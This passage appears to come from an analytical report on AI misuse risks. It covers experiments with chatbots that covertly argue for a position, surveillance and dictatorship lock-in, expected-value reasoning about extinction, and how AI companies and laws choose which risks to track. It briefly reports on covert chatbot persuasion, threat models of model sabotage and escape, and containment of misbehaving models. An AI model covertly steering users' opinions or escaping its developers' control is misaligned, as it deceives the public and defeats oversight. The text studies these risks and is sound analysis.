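The secret campaign moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the open conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the secret campaign ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on this question could be zero. A more sensitive scale combining three questions showed a small effect, though only just.

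Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged conversations about the economy, 40% of the treated group never saw the topic mentioned. But passing remarks also seem to be weakly persuasive. People who did see the topic mentioned moved only about a fifth as much as those who had the open conversation, and those with more chances to see it moved no further.

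The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If that effect faded as fast as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found, it would shrink from 21 points to about 3 within a year. The two methods might then have much more similar effects, and neither would seem able to change a country's beliefs permanently.

A small shift could still decide a close election. Suppose half of all voters use a chatbot that secretly favours one candidate, and it changes the votes of 1% of them. Then 0.5% of all votes move from one candidate to the other, which changes the margin by one percentage point. However, Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

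### What this means for rule by persuasion

These experiments count against scenarios in which AI propaganda converts whole populations. In Martin's *Silent Strings*, a coalition spreads a totalitarian ideology around the world mostly without force. That would require people to accept lasting changes against their interests, in countries where rival parties and broadcasters argued back. The best evidence so far shows a temporary shift in opinion on ordinary policy questions after a conversation that people were paid to have.

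An established dictatorship would have some advantages that the researchers lacked. In the experiment, people whose chatbot covertly argued for a position rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company would lose customers, but a government that had banned every other chatbot would keep its users. It could also train the model to persuade, have it argue openly, and keep it repeating the message for decades. Nobody has tested what happens to children who grow up with a chatbot that always takes the government's side.

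Even a dictatorship would struggle to hold people's attention. In one week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite. Taking power by force doesn't depend on that attention. A coup needs most people to hesitate for a few days, but it doesn't need to change their political beliefs. The persuasion experiments are therefore a good reason to doubt *Silent Strings*, but they have almost no bearing on the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe.

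### Keeping power

Dictatorships have always ended eventually. Leaders die, generals rebel, crowds fill the streets or foreign armies invade. If a regime has the same chance of ending every year, the chance that it survives is

P(survival) = (1 − yearly chance of ending)^years

A regime with a 2% chance of losing power each year has about a 13% chance of lasting a century. If AI surveillance cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, the regime would have about a 90% chance of lasting a century, but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. Lock-in in the strict sense therefore requires the yearly risk to fall almost to zero and stay there.

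AI might reduce several of these dangers. Automated forces don't rebel unless someone takes control of them, and a world government has no foreign enemies. Martin mentions that life-extending medicine could keep the same leaders in place for much longer than now. Martin still expects some dissent to survive, and gives the totalitarian scenarios only middling severity scores because many such regimes might be terrible without being permanent.

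A regime that lasted only a century would still be a disaster for several generations. It could also make lock-in more likely by using that time to remove the remaining threats to its rule. History is little help in estimating the chance of lock-in, because no government has ever ruled the whole world or had machines that could replace its police.

### When safety seems to require surveillance

Some of the other dangers from AI misuse could push free societies towards the same kind of control. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's example is nuclear weapons, had they turned out to be easy to make. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make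 such devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance.

If one person in ten million would use such a weapon, a world of 8 billion people would have 800 attackers. To keep the expected number of successful attacks below one, the police would have to stop more than 799 of them, which they could hardly do without watching nearly everyone. Monitoring that wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent people would produce 8 million false suspects, or 10,000 for every real attacker.

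Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors what they do. He recognises that it could serve a tyranny, and he does not conclude that the world should build it. A system that can find 800 secret attackers can also find the organisers of a strike or an opposition party, which would protect the government from its citizens.

Martin's *Freedom in Security* scenario shows how a democracy might become a dictatorship without anyone planning it. After repeated terrorist attacks, governments introduce temporary surveillance and then find other uses for it. Martin points to the growth of the American security state after the attacks of September 2001, and thinks people get used to being watched more easily than they expect. But courts, interest groups and public opinion also restrain governments, so Martin considers wider police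 powers or limits on speech much more likely than totalitarianism. If the terrorists' weapons were dangerous enough, some of those measures might even be necessary.

How much surveillance is justified depends mostly on how easy mass destruction becomes. The trials so far don't show that ordinary people can make biological weapons with AI's help, so the case for watching everyone is currently weak. Controls on dangerous materials and on access to the most capable models affect far fewer people than mass surveillance would. These controls would be less useful if anyone could get the same help from open-weight models, and the pressure for broader surveillance would then grow.

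If a democracy did adopt such a system, it would need limits that the people running it couldn't remove. In Mali, a legal safeguard was removed from the software because one user asked. A court or legislature with its own technical staff would be harder to get around, provided it could inspect the system and order it shut down.

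## Should a small chance of a far larger disaster come before a likelier, smaller one?

A disaster that would kill everyone can deserve more attention than one that would kill thousands, even if it is hundreds of times less likely. But the size of a danger doesn't show how much working on it could help. The probabilities of the largest disasters are also mostly guesses, and philosophers disagree about whether to act on very small probabilities.

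### Expected harm, and what a grant buys

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next decade brings a 5% chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people and a 0.01% chance of one that kills all 8 billion people alive. Multiplying each death toll by its probability gives the expected harm:

- Smaller attack: 5% × 100,000 = 5,000 expected deaths
- Extinction: 0.01% × 8 billion = 800,000 expected deaths

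Extinction is 500 times less likely here but would do 80,000 times as much harm, so its expected harm is 160 times as great. That would be enough reason to put extinction first if a funder could pay to remove either danger completely.

In practice, a grant reduces a danger by some fraction. Say it could cut the expected harm of the smaller attack by 10%, by helping hospitals prepare for a weapon that doctors already understand. Spent on extinction, the same money might achieve a cut of only 0.01%, because nobody knows which weapon to prepare for. Then the grant saves:

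- Smaller attack: 10% × 5,000 = 500 expected lives
- Extinction: 0.01% × 800,000 = 80 expected lives

Preventing the smaller attack is now the better use of the money because it is more tractable, meaning that a given amount of extra work removes more of the problem. But if the grant could cut the extinction risk by a little over 0.06%, preventing extinction would come first again, and no one can measure a grant's effect that precisely.

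Tractability usually falls as more people work on a problem, because the first ones take the easiest useful jobs. If every further grant removed a tenth of what remained of the smaller danger, the second would save 450 expected lives, the third 405, and the nineteenth only 75. A funder should then switch to preventing extinction, where the first grant would still save 80. This is why neglectedness, or how little work a problem receives relative to its size, matters to funders. But a problem can also be neglected because nobody can think of anything useful to do about it, as may be true of defending against nanoweapons.

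Surveys of how worried people are can't replace this calculation. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* describes a survey in which 73% of the AI researchers who answered had substantial or extreme concern about AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and 86% had that level of concern about the spread of false information. The answers don't show whether an outcome worried respondents because it seemed likely or because it seemed terrible. They also don't show what anyone could do about it.

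### When the probability is a guess

The 0.01% chance of extinction was a single invented number. Suppose instead that a funder considers three values equally likely: 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. The average is

(0.001 + 0.00001 + 0.0000001) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.00034

or about 1 in 3,000, which makes the expected harm about 2.7 million deaths. About 99% of that comes from the 1-in-1,000 case. If the funder found out that this guess had no basis and dropped it, the expected harm would fall to about 40,000 deaths.

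Estimates of other AI risks have the same feature. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but warned that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and preferred to show the whole range.

The range is a better description of what people know than the average is. The average still matters for a decision, because preventive work would save the most lives in the pessimistic case. But a funder who relies on the average is in effect relying on the most pessimistic guess, and should find out who made it and why.

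### Why extinction might count for more

The calculations so far count only people alive today. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that this leaves out most of what makes extinction bad. In a 1984 passage quoted in Philosophy Now's *What's The Worst That Could Happen*, he compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. He saw a much bigger one between the two wars, because survivors of the 99% war could eventually rebuild, and humanity might then continue for a very long time.

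Nick Bostrom put numbers on this. If Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be

(1 billion × 1 billion) ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ future lives

In *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths* (Cold Takes), Karnofsky writes that an ambitious person who concentrates on today's world might prevent 10,000 early deaths. Cutting the chance of extinction by 1% of 1% of 1% of 1% would help about 100 million people, nearly all of them not yet born. The invented grant for reducing extinction risk achieves a reduction of that size (0.01% of 0.01%). If future lives count fully, it is therefore worth about 100 million lives instead of 80, far more than the 500 from the other grant.

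The main objection is that people who never exist don't miss anything, so preventing a death matters more than making a new life possible. Most people seem to share that view, at least at first. The Psychologist reports that researchers gave 1,251 members of the British public several versions of Parfit's comparison. In one version, the lesser catastrophe killed 80% of people, and fewer than a quarter of respondents thought the difference between that catastrophe and extinction was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and that one. They may have been counting deaths, since 80% of today's population is 6.4 billion people and the rest is 1.6 billion. Their answer doesn't refute Parfit, but it means a government that spent public money based on his reasoning would be acting on a minority view.

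Someone who gives no weight to future lives still has to count 8 billion deaths, so the 800,000 expected deaths in the first calculation don't depend on Parfit's argument.

Few kinds of misuse would plausibly kill everyone. Anthropic considers extinction from a pathogen alone implausible, Martin thinks a nuclear war probably wouldn't cause it, and 80,000 Hours says the same of cyberwarfare unless it gives someone access to other weapons. Any extra weight for the larger disaster then has to come from the chance that a smaller one leads to permanent collapse. According to Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, Parfit's view implies that almost all of the severity of a global catastrophe lies in its long-term effects. For example, a pandemic might kill 70 million people and have a 1-in-10,000 chance of permanently preventing recovery. If 10¹⁶ future lives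 are at stake, the expected loss from that chance is a trillion lives, about 14,000 times the direct toll. The ranking would therefore depend almost entirely on the 1-in-10,000 figure, for which there is hardly any evidence.

### How small is too small?

Strange conclusions follow if a large enough benefit can outweigh any improbability. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a donor who can give $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly save someone from malaria or to one that funds speculative physics research, which has a minuscule chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. A donor who maximises expected value must choose the physics research, even if its odds of success are 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and the malaria charity could save a billion people.

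Wilkinson uses "fanaticism" for the principle that, for any guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make a gamble with that probability of winning better than the guaranteed benefit. The principle sounds absurd, and philosophers such as Bradley Monton have proposed avoiding it by ignoring sufficiently improbable outcomes.

Barrington points out in *Deontological decision theory* (2022) that the results of that rule depend on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose an analyst ignores anything less likely than 1 in 50,000, and there are 30 separate ways to build a weapon that ends civilisation, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance. The analyst will ignore them all if they are listed one by one, but will take them seriously if they are grouped as "new weapons", with a combined risk of about 1 in 3,300. Barrington adds that people who follow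 the rule become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one if both are below the cut-off. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) raises the related problem that some gambles consist entirely of improbable outcomes, none of which anyone should ignore, such as a lottery with a million tickets that each win something.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain why the question has no easy answer. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, and then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999². Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of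 working, and dies that night.

Avoiding this requires either refusing one of the swaps, however much larger the next prize is, or denying that the last ticket must be better than the first if each is better than the one before. Beckstead and Thomas find refusing a swap about as hard to accept as taking them all.

Wilkinson thinks the alternatives are worse than fanaticism. One alternative is to put an upper limit on the value of the world, so that extra happy lives add less when there have already been many. But then a donor's right choice today could depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt. Christian Tarsney prefers a middle position. According to a summary of Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, a person may reasonably have incomplete preferences that neither require fanatical gambles nor rule them out.

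These puzzles matter less for AI misuse than they might seem to. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* notes that people routinely prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks without anyone calling them fanatics. Zvi quotes much higher estimates from Anthropic for novel weapons, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Even scenarios that need many things to happen together rarely have probabilities anywhere near as low as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

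But the chance that one funder makes the difference can be much smaller. In the invented example, the grant to prevent the smaller attack has a 1-in-200 chance of doing so (10% of 5%), while the grant to prevent extinction has a 1-in-100-million chance. A summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* describes and rejects the argument that such a chance is too small to bother with. A good reason to reject it is that 10,000 such grants would remove the whole extinction risk if their effects simply added up, yet no funder would pay for any of them if each ignored its own small contribution.

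Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that people should consider whole series of choices, and that over a long series nearly everyone would prefer always to take the option with the highest expected value. This argument works well for the smaller attack, because in a thousand independent cases with a 1-in-200 chance of success each, at least one success is more than 99% likely. For extinction, a thousand cases with a 1-in-100-million chance each would give a total chance of only 1 in 100,000, so there would almost certainly be no success at all. The worry about fanaticism is therefore a poor reason to dismiss novel weapons, but a fair reason to be uneasy about spending everything on tiny reductions in the risk of extinction.

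### Taking rough estimates less literally

A separate worry is that the estimates themselves are bad. Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this case in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Most people would sensibly choose a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5, because three reviews are weak evidence. The website BeerAdvocate handled this by adding ten imaginary reviews at the average score of 3.66 to every beer. By that method, three perfect reviews give a score of about 3.97, and 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give about 4.70.

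Karnofsky thinks estimates of how much good a project does need the same treatment. Suppose that ordinary projects have an average value of 0 on some scale and mostly fall within 1 point of it. A study then gives a new project a value of X, with a typical error of s. If both follow a bell curve, the best guess after combining them is

X ÷ (1 + s²)

An estimate of 10 becomes 5 if its typical error is 1, and about 0.1 if its typical error is 10. An estimate of 1,000 with a typical error of 1,000 becomes 0.001, so if the error grows with the claim, a more extravagant claim counts for less. Karnofsky uses this to argue against "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people if refused.

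The size of the correction depends heavily on assuming a bell curve, which makes it almost impossible for any project to be a thousand times better than usual. If projects instead differ by factors of ten, and the study is equally uncertain, an estimate of 1,000 times the usual value shrinks to about 32 times. Even after that large cut, the project would still be among the best available. War deaths seem to include many more extremes than a bell curve allows, and the benefits of preventing wars may too.

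Karnofsky's correction applies to the guess about how far a grant would reduce the risk, not to the number of people extinction would kill, which is not in doubt. The 10% for the smaller attack might come from experience with earlier outbreaks, whereas the 0.01% for extinction has no evidence behind it, so it should be reduced more. In a follow-up, GiveWell described a way to act on this without doing the calculation. A funder sets a minimum for estimated benefit, then prefers the projects with the best evidence among those that pass. This method suits feasible misuse well, but a strict version would never fund the first study of a new danger, because good evidence comes only after somebody has paid for research.

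### Policies that don't need a probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that governments should not base policy on such numbers at all. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from records of many similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact because they have seen thousands of small ones and understand the physics. There is no such record or reliable theory for extinction caused by AI, so the estimates are personal judgements.

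Those judgements differ enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the skilled forecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower than that. (The question included AI that escapes human control, so misuse would account for only part of any of these figures.)

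A forecaster's good track record doesn't tell us much about her estimates of rare disasters either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster whose probabilities are all correct, except that she never gives one below 1%. By one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that she was worse than a perfect forecaster, so she could overestimate the probability of every rare disaster ten-thousandfold without anyone noticing.

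They care about this because some proposed policies, such as restricting open models, limit people's freedom, and they think a democracy should justify such limits to its citizens with more than a guess. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, also by Narayanan and Kapoor, recommends resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover. Many of its proposals are "no regret" measures, worth having however AI turns out, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose relying mainly on keeping powerful AI in few hands, because one leaked model could defeat the plan.

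A reader, Aryeh Englander, replied on AI Snake Oil (the newsletter's earlier name) that if nobody knows the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Englander added that policies should also work if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restrictions would probably make things worse, but that is also a confident forecast about something uncertain.

A funder also can't avoid relying on probabilities by refusing to state them. With the invented figures for what a grant achieves, funding work against the smaller attack makes sense only if the chance of extinction is below about 1 in 1,600, so a funder who makes that choice is acting as though the chance is that low.

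Resilience also can't undo the worst outcomes. A society can recover from a power cut or an epidemic but not from extinction, and a dictatorship that nobody can remove would control the institutions meant to help people resist it. For those outcomes, resilience has to work early, by stopping a smaller disaster from growing.

The argument is much stronger for feasible misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that software companies survived earlier waves of attacks by fixing flaws faster and paying people who reported them. But they admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are still badly defended, and that governments have done little about it because resilience needs many agencies to cooperate for years. Resilience is therefore less tractable than it first appears, since it depends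 on competent government.

### Research that could change the decision

Research can reduce uncertainty that comes from ignorance, but not uncertainty that comes from chance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Any of the other three sides could have a star, so the chance of rolling one could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. Looking at those sides would show exactly what the chance is.

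Lohn suggests asking experts how likely a disaster is and how strong the evidence is for and against it. Two experts might both say 25%, but one might have enough evidence to be sure of that figure, while the other has very little, a quarter of it for the disaster and the rest against. A new study is unlikely to change the first expert's estimate but could change the second's a lot. Lohn thinks cyberattacks are common enough for ordinary statistics to be useful, but that we are mostly ignorant about existential risks.

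The value of reducing ignorance depends on what people would do differently. Return to the funder with three equally likely guesses about extinction. A grant to reduce that risk would save 800 expected lives if the chance is 1 in 1,000, 8 if it is 1 in 100,000, and less than one if it is 1 in 10 million. The average is about 269, so the funder chooses the smaller attack and saves 500. Now suppose a study could reveal which guess is right. One time in three, the funder would switch to extinction and save 800, and otherwise would stay with 500:

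(800 + 500 + 500) ÷ 3 = 600

If smaller grants do proportionally less good, the study is worth funding if it takes less than a sixth of the money. It would be worth much more if dozens of other funders could use the answer.

A study that could only distinguish 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million would not help this funder, because the smaller attack comes first in both cases. A useful study could confirm or rule out the pessimistic guess. For example, researchers could study whether AI can replace the scarce specialists needed for novel weapons, or how many groups are trying to build them. Karnofsky made a similar point for GiveWell in 2011, arguing that sceptical investigation matters most when people value one option far above the others on thin evidence. Such research might also show attackers what works, so some results would have to stay private.

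Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how malicious people actually use AI, because public databases rely on what journalists report. Reports from AI companies have since filled part of this gap.

### When to start

Work on a risk can also come too early. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord compared people's view of distant dangers to nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on a remote threat may discover that they chose the wrong threat or the wrong solution, or that others would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought that specific research done decades ahead might have less than a tenth of the value of the same work done later.

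Other work benefits from an early start. Training people, attracting others to the field and working out which problems matter all make later efforts more productive, and Ord thought they could be worth ten times as much if done early. Some projects also have stages that must be done in order. If a defence needs four such stages of two years each, it takes eight years no matter how many people join.

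When Ord wrote this, surveys suggested that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gave a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years and about a one-in-five chance of its arriving within five years. A project that takes five years therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, Ord guesses that it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the risk of being late. Ord also recommends hedging against an early arrival, because people are least prepared for it and few are working on it yet.

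Some work on misuse needs a shorter schedule. Repairing hospital software is urgent because attackers can already use AI against it. There may be more time to prepare for new weapons, but it could still be short. According to 80,000 Hours, physicists first had the idea of nuclear weapons only twelve years before the bombing of Hiroshima. A defence that took fifteen years to build would have been ready in time only if work on it had started about three years before anyone had that idea.

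The way to deal with both problems is to start early on measures that don't depend on guessing the threat correctly. A permanent team that can run laboratory trials will be useful whichever models come next, whereas a test designed around one model may be out of date before it ends, as happened to Active Site. Stronger public-health laboratories would also be useful against a pathogen that nobody has yet imagined.

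### Measures that help against both

Some measures reduce both feasible and speculative dangers. Hospitals that can cope with a sudden wave of patients save lives in a natural epidemic, a laboratory accident, or an attack with a known or novel weapon. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would hinder attackers whether or not they used AI. A reliable line between governments for checking whether an alarm is false would help with today's missiles and with faster ones.

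Such a measure can be the best choice even if it isn't the best against either danger. Suppose it is 90% as effective against each danger as a grant aimed only at that danger, so that it cuts the harm from the smaller attack by 9% and from extinction by 0.009%. The table shows the expected lives each grant would save, depending on the true chance of extinction.

| Chance of extinction | Grant for the smaller attack | Grant for extinction | Shared measure |
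|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 800 | 1,170 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 500 | 8 | 457 |
| 1 in 10 million | 500 | under 1 | 450 |
| Average of the three | 500 | 269 | 692 |

The shared measure does much better if the pessimistic guess is right, and saves at most 50 fewer expected lives if it is wrong. A funder could choose it without first settling the argument about tiny probabilities. But if the overlap were so poor that the measure did only half as well as each specialised grant, its average would be about 385 expected lives, and the grant against the smaller attack would be the better choice.

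Other measures reduce one danger and increase another. Mass surveillance could stop some attackers but also help a dictator. Allowing only a few companies to run the most capable models would make the models harder for criminals to get, but would also leave a would-be dictator with fewer companies to control. Releasing those models openly would have the opposite effects. Evaluating any of these measures requires subtracting the lives it puts at risk from the lives it saves, but most published arguments for them include an estimate of only one of these numbers.

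## How do AI companies and governments decide which misuse risks to work on?

AI companies and lawmakers largely agree on working to prevent the misuse of AI for biological weapons, which appear on every major list of AI dangers. They disagree about cyberattacks and propaganda, and hardly any list deals directly with a government or an AI company using AI to take power. This is partly because the rules for choosing risks favour dangers that can be detected by testing a model.

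### Anthropic's four criteria

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concentrates on a few dangers to avoid spreading its effort too thin. It chooses them by four criteria:

- High potential damage combined with a high likelihood of that damage.
- A clear role for AI, beyond what other technologies and background conditions contribute.
- A check against history. Attacks that have been rare or done little damage rank lower, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern.
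- Further factors, such as whether work on one danger helps with others, and whether an attack would come with little warning.

The first criterion is expected harm, which Anthropic sometimes estimates roughly and sometimes judges informally. It explains most of the preference for biological weapons that could cause a pandemic over chemical ones. Anthropic cites a projection from the International Monetary Fund that COVID-19 would cost the world $28 trillion in lost output between 2020 and 2025. If a similar pandemic had a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss would be

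1% × $28 trillion = $280 billion a year

It would take 28 chemical attacks a year, each doing $10 billion of damage (an invented figure), to match that. Anthropic also expects that attackers would need many smaller chemical attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give the authorities chances to catch them, whereas a biological attack might come without warning.

The historical record is a less decisive criterion. Aum Shinrikyo killed more people with a chemical weapon in Tokyo than the anthrax letters killed in the United States, so the record of terrorism alone wouldn't put biology first. Anthropic puts it first by counting natural pandemics as evidence of how much damage a pathogen can do, and by arguing that AI could overcome the lack of skill that has held attackers back. Both arguments are reasonable, but a historical criterion can't exclude many risks if it allows an exception whenever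 AI might change the pattern.

Anthropic left out radiological and nuclear weapons based on the second criterion, because attackers lack materials more than knowledge. It works on nuclear risks separately with the US Department of Energy. Amazon's planning trial is a reason to reconsider this exclusion, since it found meaningful uplift for radiological weapons, although a better plan still doesn't give attackers the materials.

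### Where cyberattacks went

The February report has four categories of catastrophic risk: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. Cyber misuse is not among them, and Anthropic handles it mainly through the team that investigates and bans malicious users, which also wrote the September report on misuse.

This follows from Anthropic's definition of "catastrophic" as harm on the level of "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Few cyberattacks would do nearly that much harm. The company also thinks people can build defences against cyberattacks more easily than against pathogens.

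The August report covers nearly the same risks as the earlier one. A LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, counts three threat models instead of four, because known and novel weapons now share a section. Sabotage has become "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Zvi finds it odd that cyber misuse still has no section of its own. He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone aren't catastrophic enough, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice. Recent cybersecurity incidents were one of Anthropic's reasons for raising its rating for misalignment.

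The legal framework that Anthropic recommends to lawmakers on its website gives priority to biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The company therefore wants the law to treat cyberattacks as a catastrophic risk, although its own risk reports leave them out. This may be because a law also has to deal with developers that don't investigate their users.

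### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, sets five tests for the dangers it tracks:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a chain of causes by which advanced AI would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of the model abilities that matter for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could mean thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
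- **Net new:** people couldn't have caused the same outcome at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

A danger has to pass all five, whereas Anthropic weighs its criteria against each other. That makes a large difference to borderline cases. If a danger had an 80% chance of passing each test independently, its chance of passing all of them would be

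0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

Three categories met OpenAI's tests for tracking: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons under "research categories", which might cause severe harm but don't yet meet the tests. It stopped tracking persuasion, which it now handles through its rules for users.

OpenAI therefore counts cyberattacks among the most serious dangers. Of the framework's two thresholds, High requires safeguards before a model's release, and Critical requires them during development too. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, making it the first model to reach that threshold in any category. With the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI probably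 differs from Anthropic partly because a cyberattack could reach OpenAI's financial threshold without killing anyone.

The five tests may not last. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra came near the Critical level. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, internal use, and public release. OpenAI now trains its strongest models without live internet access and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage.

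These changes affect when OpenAI acts more than which kinds of misuse it looks for. Containment during research and alignment tests before staff use mainly protect against a model that misbehaves. Misuse becomes a concern mostly at the third stage, when the public gets access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, has a similar emphasis. It calls for a structured argument about risk before a training run continues, and one of its three parts is about investigating misaligned behaviour.

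### What DeepMind and the laws cover

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* identifies ways a model could contribute to severe harm, then the minimum ability the model would need to do so. Its misuse thresholds cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation, where a model could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a threshold for manipulation. The persuasion experiments described earlier give some support to DeepMind's decision to test for it.

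The European Union's AI Act defines a "systemic risk" as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or their foreseeable effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no threshold for deaths. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which requires signatories to assess four risks and look for others. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Under the code, a risk is more likely to count as systemic if, for example, it develops quickly, its effects are irreversible, or a few people could trigger it.

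California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" much more narrowly. A single incident must pass the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage, and a model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
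- escaped the control of its developer or user

The second condition leaves out much of the cyber misuse already under way. In the cases Anthropic described, people chose the victims and reviewed what the AI had stolen. If a similar attack did $2 billion of damage, a court might well decide that the criminals' supervision counted as meaningful oversight, which would put the attack outside the definition.

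The companies have responded to these laws differently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic ones, and assesses them together. According to OpenAI (2026), the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic keeps its own definition of "catastrophic" and addresses the legal thresholds in separate documents.

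| Pathway | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes, with a separate threshold for novel ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No | Research category | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Outside the risk reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight |
| Mass manipulation | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
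| Using AI to seize or keep power | Partly, through automated research | No | No | An example to consider | No |
| Reckless military use | No | No | No | No | No |

"No" means only that the document sets no threshold or specific duty. A company may still forbid the use in its terms of service, as Anthropic does with many scams and influence operations.

### Who watches the government and the company?

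Power centralisation is nearly absent from the table, although the Delphi panel's experts chose it as a top concern almost as often as weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic comes closest to covering this risk. It tracks automated research partly because very fast progress could disrupt the balance of power "both within and between nations". The August report gives the example of an authoritarian regime that builds a self-reinforcing lead in AI and uses it to wage war and watch its citizens.

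Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also considers misuse from inside the company. It recommends that once AI can automate research, developers should stop employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on use. This recommendation is in version 3.4, from July, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December.

But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations on its own. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for concerning behaviour, including by insiders. A rewrite of the policy in February separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. The older version required Anthropic to have certain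 safeguards at each level of capability.

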